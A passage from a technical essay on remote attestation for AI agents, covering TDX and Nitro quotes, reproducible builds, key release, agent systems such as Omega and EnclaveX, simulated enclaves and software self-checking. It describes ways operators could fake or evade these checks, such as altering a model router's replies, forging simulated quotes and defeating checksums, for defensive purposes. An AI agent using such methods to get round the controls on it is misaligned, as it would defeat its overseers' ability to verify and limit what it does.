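Accounts of dstack also disagree about which register holds the measurement of the initial ramdisk, a temporary file system that the kernel uses while starting. zkSecurity says it is RTMR1, while Phala says it is RTMR2. A verifier should therefore compute its reference values from the exact release in use, and dstack has a tool that does this on a computer without TDX.

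The audit also shows that a machine can match every reference value and still be poorly protected. zkSecurity found that the production image contained the QEMU guest agent, a program that takes commands from the host, and that the firmware build trusted the host's virtual-machine software. Phala addressed the findings in a later release. Until then, an enclave running the earlier image could have produced a valid quote with all the expected digests.

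### From a digest back to readable source

A reviewer reads source code, but a quote contains the digest of a compiled image, and the reviewer can't tell from the digest which source the image came from. Zhou and colleagues list the ways the image can differ from the source: a developer deploys something other than the published code, an intruder alters the image while a server is building it, or a compromised compiler inserts instructions that aren't in the source.

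Reproducible builds close most of this gap. Write *B*(*s*, *r*) for the image that results from source *s* and recipe *r*, where the recipe fixes the compiler, the libraries and every setting. The build is reproducible if everyone who runs it gets the same image, bit for bit. The measurement is then

*m* = *H*(*B*(*s*, *r*))

and an auditor can read *s*, run the build on a separate computer and compare the result with the quote. Ordinary builds fail this test for dull reasons. Compilers and packaging tools write the current time, the name of a folder or an arbitrary order of files into the image, so two honest builds of the same source have different digests. Developers have to find and remove each of these differences.

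An auditor who reproduces the refund agent's build no longer has to trust the retailer's build server, but does have to trust the compiler in the build recipe, since a malicious compiler would give everyone the same altered image.

Zhou and colleagues made dstack's operating system reproducible, but they consider reproducible builds impractical for many complex applications. For those, they offer a build inside an enclave, which fetches an exact snapshot of the source, compiles it and produces a quote that covers the result. This is easier for developers, but the auditor has to rely on the hardware, rather than an independent rebuild, to show that the build was not tampered with.

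Even a perfect link between running code and its source helps only if somebody reads the source. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built an attested relay between agents and model providers and kept its trusted path to 851 lines. To test whether a user could have it audited cheaply, they planted ten violations of its security rules and gave the code to two commercial coding agents. One found eight and the other all ten. Ten violations make a small test, and planted ones may be easier to find than those programmers miss.

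Some of the measured code may have no public source. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* cites recommendations, including some from national cybersecurity agencies, that treat open-source firmware as necessary for independent verification. If a cloud provider keeps its firmware closed, the verifier can confirm that the digest matches the one the provider published, but must trust the provider about what the firmware does.

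### Keys that only the approved agent receives

A quote has no effect unless somebody acts on it. The most direct way to do so is to have a key service hold a secret the agent needs and release it only if the measurements in the agent's quote match the expected ones. For the refund agent, the secret could be the credential that the payment processor requires with each order. The retailer's administrator could still start a copy with the limit at $1,000, but the key service would not give that copy the credential, so the customer with the $640 claim would not get paid without approval.

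NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* applies this to model weights. A company may want to run its model on a customer's servers without letting the customer's staff copy it, so the weights stay encrypted until a key broker has checked the evidence. The decryption key then goes directly into protected memory. NVIDIA says the design does not fix flaws in the application or secure its network connections, and that the operator of the servers can always refuse to run the workload.

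Processors can also derive encryption keys from a secret inside the chip, but then only that machine can read the data, and the data is lost if the machine breaks. dstack's key service instead derives each application's keys from a root key and the application's identifier, so an approved copy on another machine gets the same keys. A smart contract, which is a program on a public blockchain, holds the list of approved code versions. The contract can require several signatures before it adds a version, for example from a developer and an outside auditor. Under that rule, no single employee of the retailer could approve a refund agent with a higher limit.

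This puts a lot of trust in the key service, since whoever controls the root key can decrypt everything. Phala therefore runs the service in an enclave with its own quote, and RTMR3 records which key service an application used. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to store the root key. In the first, every server in the service has a full copy, so the service survives as long as one server does, but a break-in at any of them exposes the key. The second splits the key into shares and requires some number *t* of them to use it, so an intruder who steals *t* − 1 shares learns nothing about the key.

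A key service also cannot take back a key it has released. If somebody later finds a flaw in the approved version, the operator has to issue new keys and re-encrypt the data.

### Whose signature the verifier accepts

The four main technologies differ in which organisation controls the root of trust and in what the signature covers.

| Technology | What signs | What the signature covers | Whom the verifier trusts |
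|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Intel's quoting enclave | Initial contents, four runtime registers, data field | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A security processor inside the AMD chip | Initial contents, data field | AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon's hypervisor | Digests of the enclave's image, data from the caller | Amazon, which also runs the machine |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | The GPU itself | The GPU's identity, firmware and security mode | NVIDIA, and the maker of the main processor |

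With Intel and AMD, the company that signs the attestation report is usually not the company that runs the server. To fake a quote, a cloud provider would have to defeat the chip maker's protections or get its help. AMD's security processor hashes each page of initial memory, along with its position and permissions, into a launch digest, as Huang and colleagues describe. AMD's signed report has no equivalent of Intel's four runtime registers, so a system that measures later stages on AMD hardware needs registers in software, usually a virtual TPM that the launch digest covers.

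Amazon designs the Nitro hardware, runs the hypervisor on it and signs the attestation. The signature is good evidence for a shopper who distrusts the retailer, because the retailer cannot forge it. It is much weaker evidence for someone who distrusts Amazon, because no outside company vouches for the machine.

A single deployment can also have two roots of trust. According to Phala, on Google's cloud, Intel's hardware attests to the TDX registers, while Google's certificate authority certifies a virtual TPM that measures the boot loader and kernel. dstack includes a digest of the TDX quote in the data that the virtual TPM signs, which ties both pieces of evidence to the same machine. A verifier that relies on the virtual TPM's measurements still has to trust Google.

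An agent that runs its own model usually needs a graphics processor (GPU), which the main processor's quote does not cover. On NVIDIA's H100 and H200, Schambach and colleagues explain, software inside the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a report signed with a key it generated at start-up. A permanent key in the device certifies the start-up key. The software verifies the chain of certificates back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then downloads reference values for the installed driver and firmware and compares them with the report. The two processors also set up a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them.

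Hardware attestation does not by itself identify the model. A GPU with perfect firmware will still run altered weights, so software inside the enclave has to hash the weights separately before loading them.

### Three systems built for agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware, with an NVIDIA H100 for the model. Its core is the Trusted Agent Platform. Giving each agent a separate confidential virtual machine is less practical, because one took about 18 seconds to start and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per server.

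Omega divides the virtual machine into three privilege levels that the processor enforces. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the platform and the program that manages the agents run at the middle one, and the agents and the model run at the lowest. A hijacked agent should therefore be unable to alter the policy checks or the measurements.

Its attestation is "differential", meaning that it measures each part only when that part changes:

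1. At start-up, the AMD chip measures the monitor. The monitor and the firmware measure the rest of the platform, which continues to start only if the digests match values stored in the monitor.
2. The first time a user connects, the user sends a nonce. The chip signs a report whose data field covers the nonce, a digest of the GPU's report and a digest of a fresh public key. One signature thus ties the processor, the GPU and the connection together.
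3. For each request, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result. It adds the stored measurements of the model, the agent's data and the agent's own policy, and returns the combined report with the answer.

For the refund agent, the third step would show which policy was in force for the $640 claim, whereas the usual quote shows only what the machine loaded at start-up. The policy language supports rules that compare a tool's arguments with fixed numbers or require permission before a call, so it should be able to express the rule about refunds over $100.

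Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output about 0.2 seconds. A first request would need almost 26 seconds for all of them, but Omega can store the larger measurements and reuse them. On web-browsing tasks, each step took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, not counting the time to compute measurements.

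Bodea and colleagues got these figures from a prototype that did not yet have the three privilege levels, and they ran the tests without the measured start-up. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. They also used an automated prover to show that if a report is valid, the result came from a genuine Omega machine, assuming that the attestation from AMD and NVIDIA works correctly. There is good evidence so far that the protocol is sound and that the design would be fast enough, but the isolation between agents is untested.

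EnclaveX, from Schambach and colleagues, addresses the risk from administrators with legitimate access. Many companies deploy containers with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command session inside a running container. If the container is in a confidential virtual machine, this gives the administrator full rights inside the protected region, while the quote from start-up is still correct. EnclaveX therefore attests the application as well as the machine. A module in the measured kernel hashes the running AI program, and a key service releases the program's secrets only after it has approved the virtual machine, the GPU and the hash. The kernel also blocks attempts to copy out the program's memory.

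In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA H200, EnclaveX was no slower than a plain confidential virtual machine. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, confidential computing reduced throughput by 35% to 63% and increased the wait for the first token by 11% to 38%. Most of this slowdown comes from encrypting and copying the data that moves between the processor and the GPU, so it shrinks when the GPU handles more requests at once. Bodea and colleagues found a throughput difference of less than 3%, but they sent only one request per second, which probably left the GPU idle much of the time. In their tests, the wait for the first token rose by 38%, from 22.7 to 31.3 milliseconds.

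Attesting the virtual machine and GPU took 1.16 seconds, and attesting the application added about 0.015 seconds. The standard deviation reported for the second figure, 0.151 seconds, is impossible for 100 positive times with that average, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. The server was a pre-production model whose quotes Intel's library could not verify, so Schambach and colleagues skipped that check. They also installed the module's signing key by hand and ignored GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognise. The benchmarks therefore show that the method is fast, but not that the whole chain works, and they did not test whether an administrator could reach the secrets.

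The third system protects the agent's connection to its model. Many agents reach a model provider through a router, a service that forwards requests and handles billing. The router can read everything and change the model's reply, so a dishonest operator could turn "look up order" into "issue refund" before the reply reached the retailer. Xie and colleagues put the router's message-handling code, the 851-line relay, into an enclave. The agent's side checks the quote before it sends any text, and billing stays outside the enclave and receives only the number of tokens. Four kinds of attack that succeeded against an ordinary router failed against this one, and the relay added about 6 milliseconds to each request.

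Xie and colleagues assume that the model provider is honest, since the provider still receives the full text and writes the reply. The same limit applies to the tools an agent calls. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes an arrangement in which each agent has its own enclave, but external tools and services remain outside the protected boundary, so the agent cannot verify them unless their operators produce their own quotes.

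## The case for simulated enclaves, and what they leave out

Hardware attestation needs a processor with a feature such as TDX, which the refund agent's developer probably doesn't have on their laptop. Testing every small change on a rented confidential virtual machine is slow. With a simulated enclave, the developer can build the whole procedure on an ordinary computer, in which the agent requests a quote, a verifier examines it, and the payment processor accepts or refuses the refund order. The quote has the usual fields, but no chip maker vouches for the key that signed it, and an administrator can change anything in it.

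### What developers gain

Marlin, which provides enclaves for other people's applications, built a local simulator because the usual development cycle takes too long. After changing even one line, a developer has to recompile the program, upload a new container image to an online registry and test it in a real enclave. In the simulator, the application runs on the developer's computer beside small servers that stand in for the enclave's services. One generates keys, another imitates the key service, and a mock attestation server uses hardcoded certificates. Docker, a common program for running containers, replaces hardware isolation. The developer supplies the same kind of Compose file as in production and can test images before uploading them.

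The dstack simulator imitates the interface of a TDX machine. According to Phala's *Local Development Guide*, the developer starts the simulator and sets one environment variable, which directs dstack's software library to it. The refund agent then requests a key, a quote and information about the machine with the same calls it would make on real hardware. The library can also replay the event log that comes with the quote, so the developer can write and test the code that checks RTMR3. When the agent moves to a TDX machine, the developer removes the variable and doesn't change the program.

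Simulators can also produce evidence that is hard to get from real machines. Suppose the developer wants to test whether the payment processor's verifier rejects a quote from a machine with outdated firmware. A well-maintained server won't produce such a quote, but the developer can simulate one by changing a number in one field. Some simulators let developers set values in the evidence directly. In Oasis's published source code for its SGX programs, a mock enclave takes its measurement from an environment variable. A development library for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, listed by Code Maven, lets developers choose the register values and sign the attestation documents with their own keys.

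### Intel's simulation mode and OpenSGX

Intel's development kit for SGX includes a simulation mode. As Intel explains in a white paper on build settings, this mode links the application with libraries that imitate the SGX instructions. The program can then run on a processor without SGX, but it has none of the hardware protection.

Simulation has not always supported the same features as the hardware. One SGX feature, Key Separation and Sharing, lets developers add their own identifiers when an enclave derives its keys. According to Intel's release notes (2026), the kit supported this feature from version 2.4, but simulation mode supported it only from version 2.19. Those versions date from November 2018 and March 2023, according to the revision history in an Intel developer guide, so for more than four years developers had to test the feature on real hardware. Similarly, the Nitro library's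 development mode answers only two of the seven kinds of request in the library's description, so developers cannot use that mode to test an agent that extends a register while it runs.

In early 2016, Jain, Desai and colleagues described a more complete imitation in *OpenSGX*, an open-source emulator for SGX research. They built it because few researchers could get the hardware. Processors with SGX had been on sale since October 2015, but in December the team knew of only five Dell laptop models that supported it. They extended QEMU, a program that imitates one processor on another, to handle 21 of the 24 SGX instructions they list. They also added a program loader, a debugger and an imitation of the operating system's services.

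OpenSGX checks every memory access, so an outside program that tries to write into the enclave causes a fault, as it would on a real chip. To try out OpenSGX, Jain and colleagues redesigned parts of Tor, the anonymity network, so that secrets such as a directory server's signing key would stay inside an enclave. OpenSGX could count how often a program crossed the enclave's boundary, but it could not measure how long the program would take on real hardware.

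The scarcity that motivated OpenSGX has passed, and QEMU's own SGX support now gives a virtual machine access to the SGX features of the real processor underneath. It cannot emulate any that are missing, according to QEMU's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*. But OpenSGX still illustrates the limits of simulation. Jain and colleagues designed it around an attacker who controls the operating system and all the hardware except the processor, yet they state that it provides "no security guarantees" because the imitated processor is itself software. The user can even set the processor's secret key with a configuration tool. A researcher can therefore use OpenSGX to test whether a program follows SGX's rules, but not to protect the program from an attacker who controls the emulator and can change those rules.

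### ElizaOS: similar output with and without hardware

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents, some of which hold cryptocurrency wallets. Its TEE plugin uses dstack, and a single setting determines where quotes come from. An archived guide, elizaOS's *Eliza in TEE*, describes three modes:

- LOCAL connects the agent to a simulator on the same Mac or Windows computer.
- DOCKER connects an agent inside a container to a simulator on the computer that hosts the container. The guide recommends it for development on Linux.
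- PRODUCTION connects the agent to a real TEE.

In the guide's example, the developer starts the simulator and asks the agent for its wallet address. The agent derives a key pair from a secret value and its own identifier, then requests a quote that covers the identifier and the public key. The log shows the 96-digit hexadecimal values of RTMR0 to RTMR3, followed by a quote of more than 2,000 digits that contains the same four values. To someone reading it, this log would look like one from a TDX machine. The guide then tells the developer to paste the quote into an online checker, and warns that the result will be "unverified" because the quote came from a simulator.

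A real enclave differs from a simulated one in the signature on its report. Fortanix's *Secure enclaves & Intel SGX* likewise explains that an SGX CPU holds the private key, so an emulator could not produce a valid attestation report. The payment processor therefore can't rely on the register values until it has checked the signature on them.

The current documentation, elizaOS's *TEE Integration*, adds a fourth mode, OFF, and tells developers to verify quotes in production, but it no longer includes the warning about simulator quotes. It also suggests DOCKER mode for staging, the testing stage before a release, so an agent could pass every staging test without producing a genuine quote. The documented reply to a status request shows that the TEE is enabled and gives the vendor's name, but not the mode. A customer therefore has to verify the quote to learn whether any hardware is involved.

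The archived guide's sample Compose file has another weakness that would remain on real hardware. The file itself sets the mode to PRODUCTION, so the compose-hash covers that setting, but the file refers to the agent's container image by the label "latest". A developer who copied the file would get a correctly signed quote that does not identify the agent's code.

### A success message from an imitated service

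A developer ran one of Intel's samples in simulation mode and got the message "Remote attestation success!", although attestation should fail in that mode. Intel explained in a support article, last reviewed in July 2021, that the sample never contacted Intel's attestation service, which checked quotes for verifiers. Instead, one of the sample's own files imitated the service and always returned a success. Another program, sgx-ra-sample, contacted the real service, and its attestation failed in simulation mode because the enclave had no hardware protection.

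The first sample was useful for learning the sequence of messages, but its success message would be the same for any enclave. The retailer could make the same mistake by testing its refund agent against a mock payment processor that accepts every quote. The test would pass whether the refund limit was $100 or $1,000.

Intel discontinued the real service, including every version of its programming interface, on 2 April 2025. As replacements, it recommended Trust Authority, a service Intel hosts, and DCAP, a set of components that an organisation can use to check quotes on its own servers. Intel has since removed the old form of attestation from the development kit, along with the library that simulated it.

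An unadapted copy of sgx-ra-sample should therefore now fail on genuine hardware as well as in simulation mode. Its failure in simulation mode used to be evidence that the service could recognise an enclave without hardware protection, but it would no longer show that. A useful test needs to check that a genuine quote passes and a simulated one fails.

### Simulator and real enclave, property by property

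| Property | Simulated enclave | Real enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Same calls, sometimes with features missing | Complete |
| Quote format | Usually the same fields | Fixed by the manufacturer or cloud provider |
| Measurement | Computed by ordinary software, or typed in by the developer | Computed by the processor or by protected code as the enclave loads |
| Memory isolation | None against an administrator | The processor blocks access from outside |
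| Key secrecy | Whoever runs the simulator can read the keys | Keys stay inside the protected region |
| Genuine signature | No | Yes, leading to the manufacturer or cloud provider |
| Protection from the host operator | None | Intended, though attacks have weakened it |
| Performance | Unrepresentative | Includes the cost of encryption, measurement and switching |

The measurement is the most misleading row, because a reader may assume that a digest in a quote was computed from code. With the Oasis mock, the developer can type in the approved digest while running a completely different program. This is convenient for testing a verifier, but the measurement is then no evidence of which program is running.

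Memory isolation and key secrecy also depend on the processor. According to Intel, no software outside a real SGX enclave can read or write the enclave's memory, whatever privileges the software has. The enclave can also obtain a sealing key, which Fortanix describes as tied to the exact program and processor. A changed program or another machine cannot read data encrypted with that key. A simulator can imitate the calculation that produces the key, but anyone who controls the simulator can repeat it and obtain the key. An elizaOS wallet created in LOCAL or DOCKER mode is therefore unsafe for real money.

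A simulated enclave can run slower or faster than a real one. In an article reviewed in July 2024, Intel advises against measuring performance in simulation mode, partly because imitated instructions run more slowly than real ones. But encryption and measurement slow real enclaves. The processor encrypts enclave data that leaves its cache, and it measures each 4-kilobyte page in 16 steps as the enclave loads. A 100-megabyte enclave has 25,600 pages, which take 409,600 steps. A retailer that wants to know how long its customers will wait has to time the agent on real hardware.

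### Debug enclaves

An enclave on genuine hardware can also run without protection, in the debug mode that developers use to find errors. Both SGX and TDX have such a mode. According to Intel's reference manual, which Kang quotes in a post on Intel's forum, outside software can access an enclave's memory in debug mode.

Debug enclaves pose a risk that simulators do not, because quotes from debug enclaves have genuine signatures. The payment processor would reject a simulated quote when it checked the signature, but a quote from the approved refund agent in debug mode would pass that check. As with TDX, the measurement would match too, so the processor could detect debug mode only by checking the separate debug flag.

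According to Intel's white paper, SGX gives the same enclave different keys in debug and production mode, so a debug copy of the refund agent could not decrypt data that the production copy had sealed. Intel's launch rules used to provide another barrier. Only keys on an approved list could sign production enclaves, and a developer's temporary key could launch an enclave only for debugging or pre-release tests. Intel removed the code that supported this list in version 2.28 of the development kit, which makes the verifier's own check of the debug flag more important.

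Amazon's design is safer because an enclave that starts in debug mode produces an attestation document in which every register contains only zeros, as AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains. These registers normally contain digests of the enclave's image, kernel and application, among other things. A verifier that compares them with the approved values will therefore reject a debug enclave, even if the verifier's developer doesn't know about debug mode. A careless policy could still accept one if it checks only Amazon's signature, or if its reference values were copied from a debug run and left at zero.

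### Virtual TPMs and who controls the imitation

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) was originally a chip, but cloud providers commonly offer a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates the chip's registers and signing key. Like a simulated enclave, a virtual TPM imitates security hardware, but its evidence can still be useful to an outsider.

Suppose the retailer rents a virtual machine from Amazon for the refund agent. The virtual TPM produces an attestation document and Amazon's hypervisor signs it, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*. As with Nitro Enclaves, the retailer's administrator has no access to the hypervisor and cannot forge the document, but the payment processor has to trust Amazon.

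The same kind of software gives no such evidence if the retailer runs it on a server in its back office. The retailer's administrator then controls the hypervisor as well, and can read the signing key or write any value into the registers. For the payment processor, a document from that server is no better evidence than a quote from the developer's laptop. The two documents could have the same format and register values but differ in who could have forged them.

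When the launch digest of an AMD confidential virtual machine covers the virtual TPM, the host operator cannot change the virtual TPM unnoticed, provided the hardware protection works. Intel, whose Trust Authority service can check such machines, describes the virtual TPM as a critical part of the chain of trust in Microsoft's version of AMD's technology. A verifier that checked only AMD's signature on one of Microsoft's machines would miss anything the virtual TPM recorded after launch.

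A virtual TPM's record can also have gaps. Amazon keeps the first two registers constant so that it can update the early boot code, which it controls, without disrupting its customers' checks. So a verifier cannot use those registers to detect a change in that code.

### What a test on a simulator supports

The five checks that a verifier makes on a TDX quote can be written as one rule. Let *S* stand for the signature, *F* for the firmware version, *B* for the debug status, *R* for the reference values and *D* for the data field, each true if the quote passes that check:

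accept = *S* and *F* and *B* and *R* and *D*

Each of the five conditions can be true or false, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations, and the verifier should accept exactly one of them. A simulator can produce all 32 in a short automatic test. Bodea and colleagues measured about 18 seconds to start one confidential virtual machine, so starting a new one for each combination would take almost ten minutes in startup time alone.

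Sending simulated quotes to the production verifier can't show whether it compares the measurements. *S* is false for every simulated quote, so the verifier would refuse quotes from both the $100 version and the $1,000 version, even if its programmer forgot to compare the measurements. The developer therefore needs a test copy of the verifier that trusts the simulator's root key. The test copy should first accept a quote in which everything is right. The developer can then break one condition at a time and see whether the test copy refuses each altered quote.

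Developers can test time limits in the same way. Oasis's code treats a quote as stale once it is more than 24 hours old, so a developer can test both sides of the limit by supplying timestamps of 23 and 25 hours, without waiting a day. The verification library described on Docs.rs takes the time as an input, so developers can also test what happens after a certificate expires.

These tests are good evidence that the programs exchange the right messages and that the verifier applies its rules. They can also show whether the refund agent, after a refusal, holds the customer's $640 claim for a person to review, as the retailer intended, or pays it anyway because of a badly written error handler. All this logic runs in ordinary software, so it should behave the same way with real quotes.

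A simulator gives much weaker evidence that the measurement covers the right files. The developer can type in a different digest and confirm that the verifier refuses it, but this does not test whether changing the refund limit changes the measurement. The test would therefore miss a limit kept in one of the settings that dstack does not measure. To find this error, the developer should change the limit in a real deployment, request a new quote and check that the register differs.

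No simulated test can show that the agent resists the host operator. If an administrator changes the limit in a simulated enclave's memory, the change succeeds because nothing protects that memory, so the test doesn't show whether TDX would block it. If an emulator such as OpenSGX blocks the change, the test shows only that the emulator imitates the hardware's access rule. The same problem applies to Nguyen and Husain's simulated attacks on Agent Trust Infrastructure.

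### Keeping simulated evidence out of production

If the production verifier inherited the test copy's trust in the simulator's key, anyone with the simulator could produce acceptable quotes for the $1,000 version. The most important precautions belong with the verifier, because a dishonest host operator can disable any check on the agent's own machine.

1. Trust only genuine roots in production. The simulator's key should exist only in the test build, and no setting should be able to add it. Oasis takes this approach on the enclave's side: the mock's typed-in measurement is available only if a developer selects it when compiling the program.
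2. Test the production verifier with both kinds of quote before each release. It should refuse one from the simulator and accept one from real hardware. A team that follows elizaOS's advice on staging would need to add the second test.
3. Refuse debug enclaves and all-zero measurements, even if the signature is valid. The Oasis mock sets the debug flag in its reports, so this rule would stop its reports even if a verifier trusted the wrong key by mistake.
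4. Compute reference values from the approved release. Values copied from a simulator may describe no real program, and values copied from a Nitro debug enclave are zeros.
5. Keep real secrets away from simulators. A key service that verifies quotes first, such as the one in dstack that *Verifying TEE Applications* describes, would withhold the payment credential from a simulated agent. Developers can use a test credential that cannot move money.
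6. Stop at start-up if the modes do not match. Intel's runtime returns an error when a simulation enclave meets the hardware version of the runtime, according to Intel's *Unable to run sgx-ra-sample in Simulation Mode*. The start-up script in Containment Chamber's *Enclave Operations*, the manual of a project that uses Nitro Enclaves, refuses debug mode when a production setting is on. Both checks catch honest mistakes, but an administrator who controls the machine can remove them.
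7. Give outsiders the quote itself. A customer who sees only a "TEE enabled" label on a dashboard has to trust the retailer, whereas a customer who receives the quote can check the signature, the debug flag and the measurements independently.

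## Can software prove itself to someone who does not control the machine?

Many machines cannot produce hardware attestation because they have no signing key beyond the host operator's reach. If the refund agent's code could answer a challenge in a way no altered version could match, the payment processor could check the code on any computer. Researchers have worked on self-checking software since the 1990s. The main difficulty, according to Surminski, Niesler and colleagues (2023), is getting trustworthy measurements from an untrusted device.

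### The argument from an approved copy

Suppose the payment processor sends a nonce *n* and asks for *H*(*n* ∥ policy file). The retailer's administrator is running the agent with an unapproved limit of $1,000 but has kept the approved file on the same disk. A small program can hash the approved file with the nonce and return the expected value, so the administrator doesn't need to break the hash function. The nonce doesn't prevent this because it only rules out answers computed before it was sent.

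More complicated challenges fail for the same reasons, which can be set out as premises:

1. The verifier sees only the messages that the machine sends.
2. The approved program holds no secret that the host operator lacks.
3. The operator can run an approved copy alongside other code without causing a delay or a shortage of memory that the verifier would notice.
4. A correct answer to the challenge does not depend on which program did the agent's work.

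The operator can answer every challenge from the approved copy while other code issues the refunds. The payment processor would get the same answers from an honest operator, so the answers can't show whether the operator is honest. The self-reports in Nguyen and Husain's ATI package have this weakness because they depend on an honest host.

Anyone who wants a better result has to make one of the premises false.

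| Way out | Premise it denies | What the verifier relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| A secret key held in hardware | 2 | The chip's protection of the key |
| A limit on time or memory | 3 | Exact knowledge of the machine |
| A proof of the computation, or a second run of it | 4 | Cryptography, or another computer |

Premise 1 is hard to deny when the verifier is remote. An auditor who visits the data centre can examine the disks instead of relying only on messages, but this shows only what is there on the day of the visit.

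### Programs that check themselves

The first attempts tried to hide the check inside the program. Software makers wanted to stop customers from removing copy protection on computers the customers controlled, so the machine's operator was their adversary from the start. *Strengthening Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code* (2005) lists three designs from 1996 to 2001 in which parts of the program compute checksums (short values similar to digests) over other parts while the program runs.

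A single checksum is easy to find and disable. *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) describes how stronger designs dealt with this. A tool inserts many overlapping checks during compilation, possibly hundreds, and the program works properly only if their results are correct. Ideally, a wrong result causes an obscure failure much later, so the check responsible is hard to locate. The method needs no special hardware or outside party, and the developers of one design reported only a slight slowdown.

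These designs rely on the operator not knowing where all the checks are. That is a weak way of denying premise 2, because the operator has the whole program and could find the checks with enough effort. Wurster and colleagues showed that the effort is unnecessary. Write *D*(*x*) for what the program gets when it reads memory address *x* as data, and *I*(*x*) for what the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from the same address. A checksum covers *D*(*x*), but the processor executes *I*(*x*), so the check is useful only if

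*D*(*x*) = *I*(*x*)

for every address it covers. On two common types of processor, UltraSparc and x86, Wurster and colleagues made this equation false by using control of the operating system. The altered program ran while every checksum came out right. The slowdown was negligible, and the same method worked against every program of this kind, wherever its checks were.

The method at first seemed impractical on three other types of processor, including ARM. *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005) extended it to those three and to most modern general-purpose processors.

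The refund agent's prompt and policy file are data, so the processor never executes them. The corresponding assumption for these files is that the checker reads the same copy the agent uses. A host operator can make that false by changing the program that reads the files.

Wurster and colleagues thought some other kinds of self-check would survive their attack. A program could check intermediate results of its calculations instead of its stored code, or keep moving and re-encrypting its code as it runs. They found such methods hard to add to existing programs or too slow for many uses. An operator can also run the program in an emulator, which imitates the processor in software. An emulator can usually defeat checksums, but it is much slower than a real processor, and a verifier that times the program might notice the delay.

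### Measuring how long the answer takes

Timing-based attestation denies premise 3. In 2004, Seshadri, Perrig, van Doorn and Khosla proposed SWATT for embedded devices, the small computers inside appliances and sensors. Pioneer applied a similar method to ordinary computers in 2005. The common procedure has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The device computes a checksum over its memory, in an order that depends on the nonce, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
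3. The device returns the result and the verifier stops the clock.
4. The verifier accepts only if the value is right and the answer arrived in time.

An altered device can still compute the correct checksum, but it must repeatedly do extra work to supply what the approved memory would have contained. Pioneer checksums only a small checking routine this way. Once that routine passes, it hashes the larger program and starts it.

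The method depends on strong assumptions. The verifier has to know the exact hardware to know how long an unmodified device should take to answer. No one can have a faster way to compute the checksum than the designers' own. The device also must not get help from another computer during the timed check.

Suppose an honest checksum takes 100 milliseconds and a forged one takes 3 milliseconds longer. The verifier subtracts the average network delay from the response time and rejects the answer if the result is more than 101.5 milliseconds. Suppose also that the delay is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.1 milliseconds, the cut-off is 15 standard deviations from both the honest and the forged time, so the verifier practically never makes a mistake. With a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the cut-off is 0.15 standard deviations from each, and the verifier rejects 44%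 of honest answers and accepts 44% of forged ones, compared with 50% of each if it tossed a coin.

The verifier can make the timing difference detectable again in two ways. It can average many answers, and about 240 would bring both error rates down to 1% if the delays are independent. Or it can request a checksum that is 100 times longer. The honest computation then takes 10 seconds and the forged one 10.3 seconds, and a difference of 300 milliseconds is easy to detect even with 10 milliseconds of variation. But the agent can do little else during those 10 seconds, and neither method helps if the verifier is wrong about the hardware, because a processor 3% faster than expected would hide the forgery.

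The longer checksum also makes outside help more dangerous. If the round trip to a helper takes 20 milliseconds, the helper has 80 milliseconds to finish the short checksum, so it would have to be 25% faster than the honest device. For the long checksum, it has 9.98 seconds and needs to be only 0.2% faster.

Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) tested such schemes on commercially available sensors. Some of the schemes relied on tight time limits, and others on a lack of free memory in which to keep malicious code. The researchers implemented two general attacks on real sensors, plus specific ones against SWATT and a related family called ICE. The schemes failed to tell a compromised sensor from a clean one, and the researchers argued that SWATT and ICE would be difficult to repair. Working attacks are stronger evidence than a theoretical objection, but these concern particular schemes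 and leave open whether a better one could work.

Nobody had stated precisely what these schemes assumed, which was part of the trouble. In *A Security Framework for Analysis and Design of Software Attestation*, Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues (2013) pointed out that ordinary cryptographic arguments don't apply, because the device has no stored secret and no trusted hardware. They defined the security goals, the attacker's abilities and the relevant properties of the device. They then described a general scheme that covers most of the published ones and derived conditions sufficient to prove it secure. So premise 3 can be false, and a device that meets the conditions can convince a verifier without a secret. The verifier still has to learn from some other source that the device meets them.

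In *Practical Analysis Framework for Software-based Attestation Scheme*, Li, Hu and colleagues included network delay in their formal criteria and found four potential vulnerabilities across SWATT and two other schemes. In a later doctoral dissertation, Surminski presents RealSWATT as the first software-based scheme for embedded systems that must meet fixed deadlines.

Timed checksums are poorly suited to an agent in the cloud. The retailer rents a virtual machine, and the cloud provider decides which processor it runs on and which other customers share that processor. The hypervisor can pause the virtual machine at any moment, so even unmodified code takes no fixed time to compute the checksum. The payment processor reaches the machine over the internet, where delays can easily vary by several milliseconds. Other computers in the same building could also help the machine compute its answer.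 A checksum shows at best what was in memory during the timed check, but the agent may issue refunds for weeks. The method works much better for a device with a known chip and a direct cable to the verifier, such as a sensor on a factory floor.

### Proving the computation

Premise 4 does not hold for a proof of computation, because the evidence depends on the work itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "verifiable computing" for cryptographic techniques that prove somebody carried out a computation correctly. Verifying the proof usually takes much less computation than repeating the work. If the proof also hides the private inputs, it is a zero-knowledge proof. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) produces such proofs for ordinary programs, so developers don't have to rewrite each program as a set of equations.

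For the refund agent, the process would work like this:

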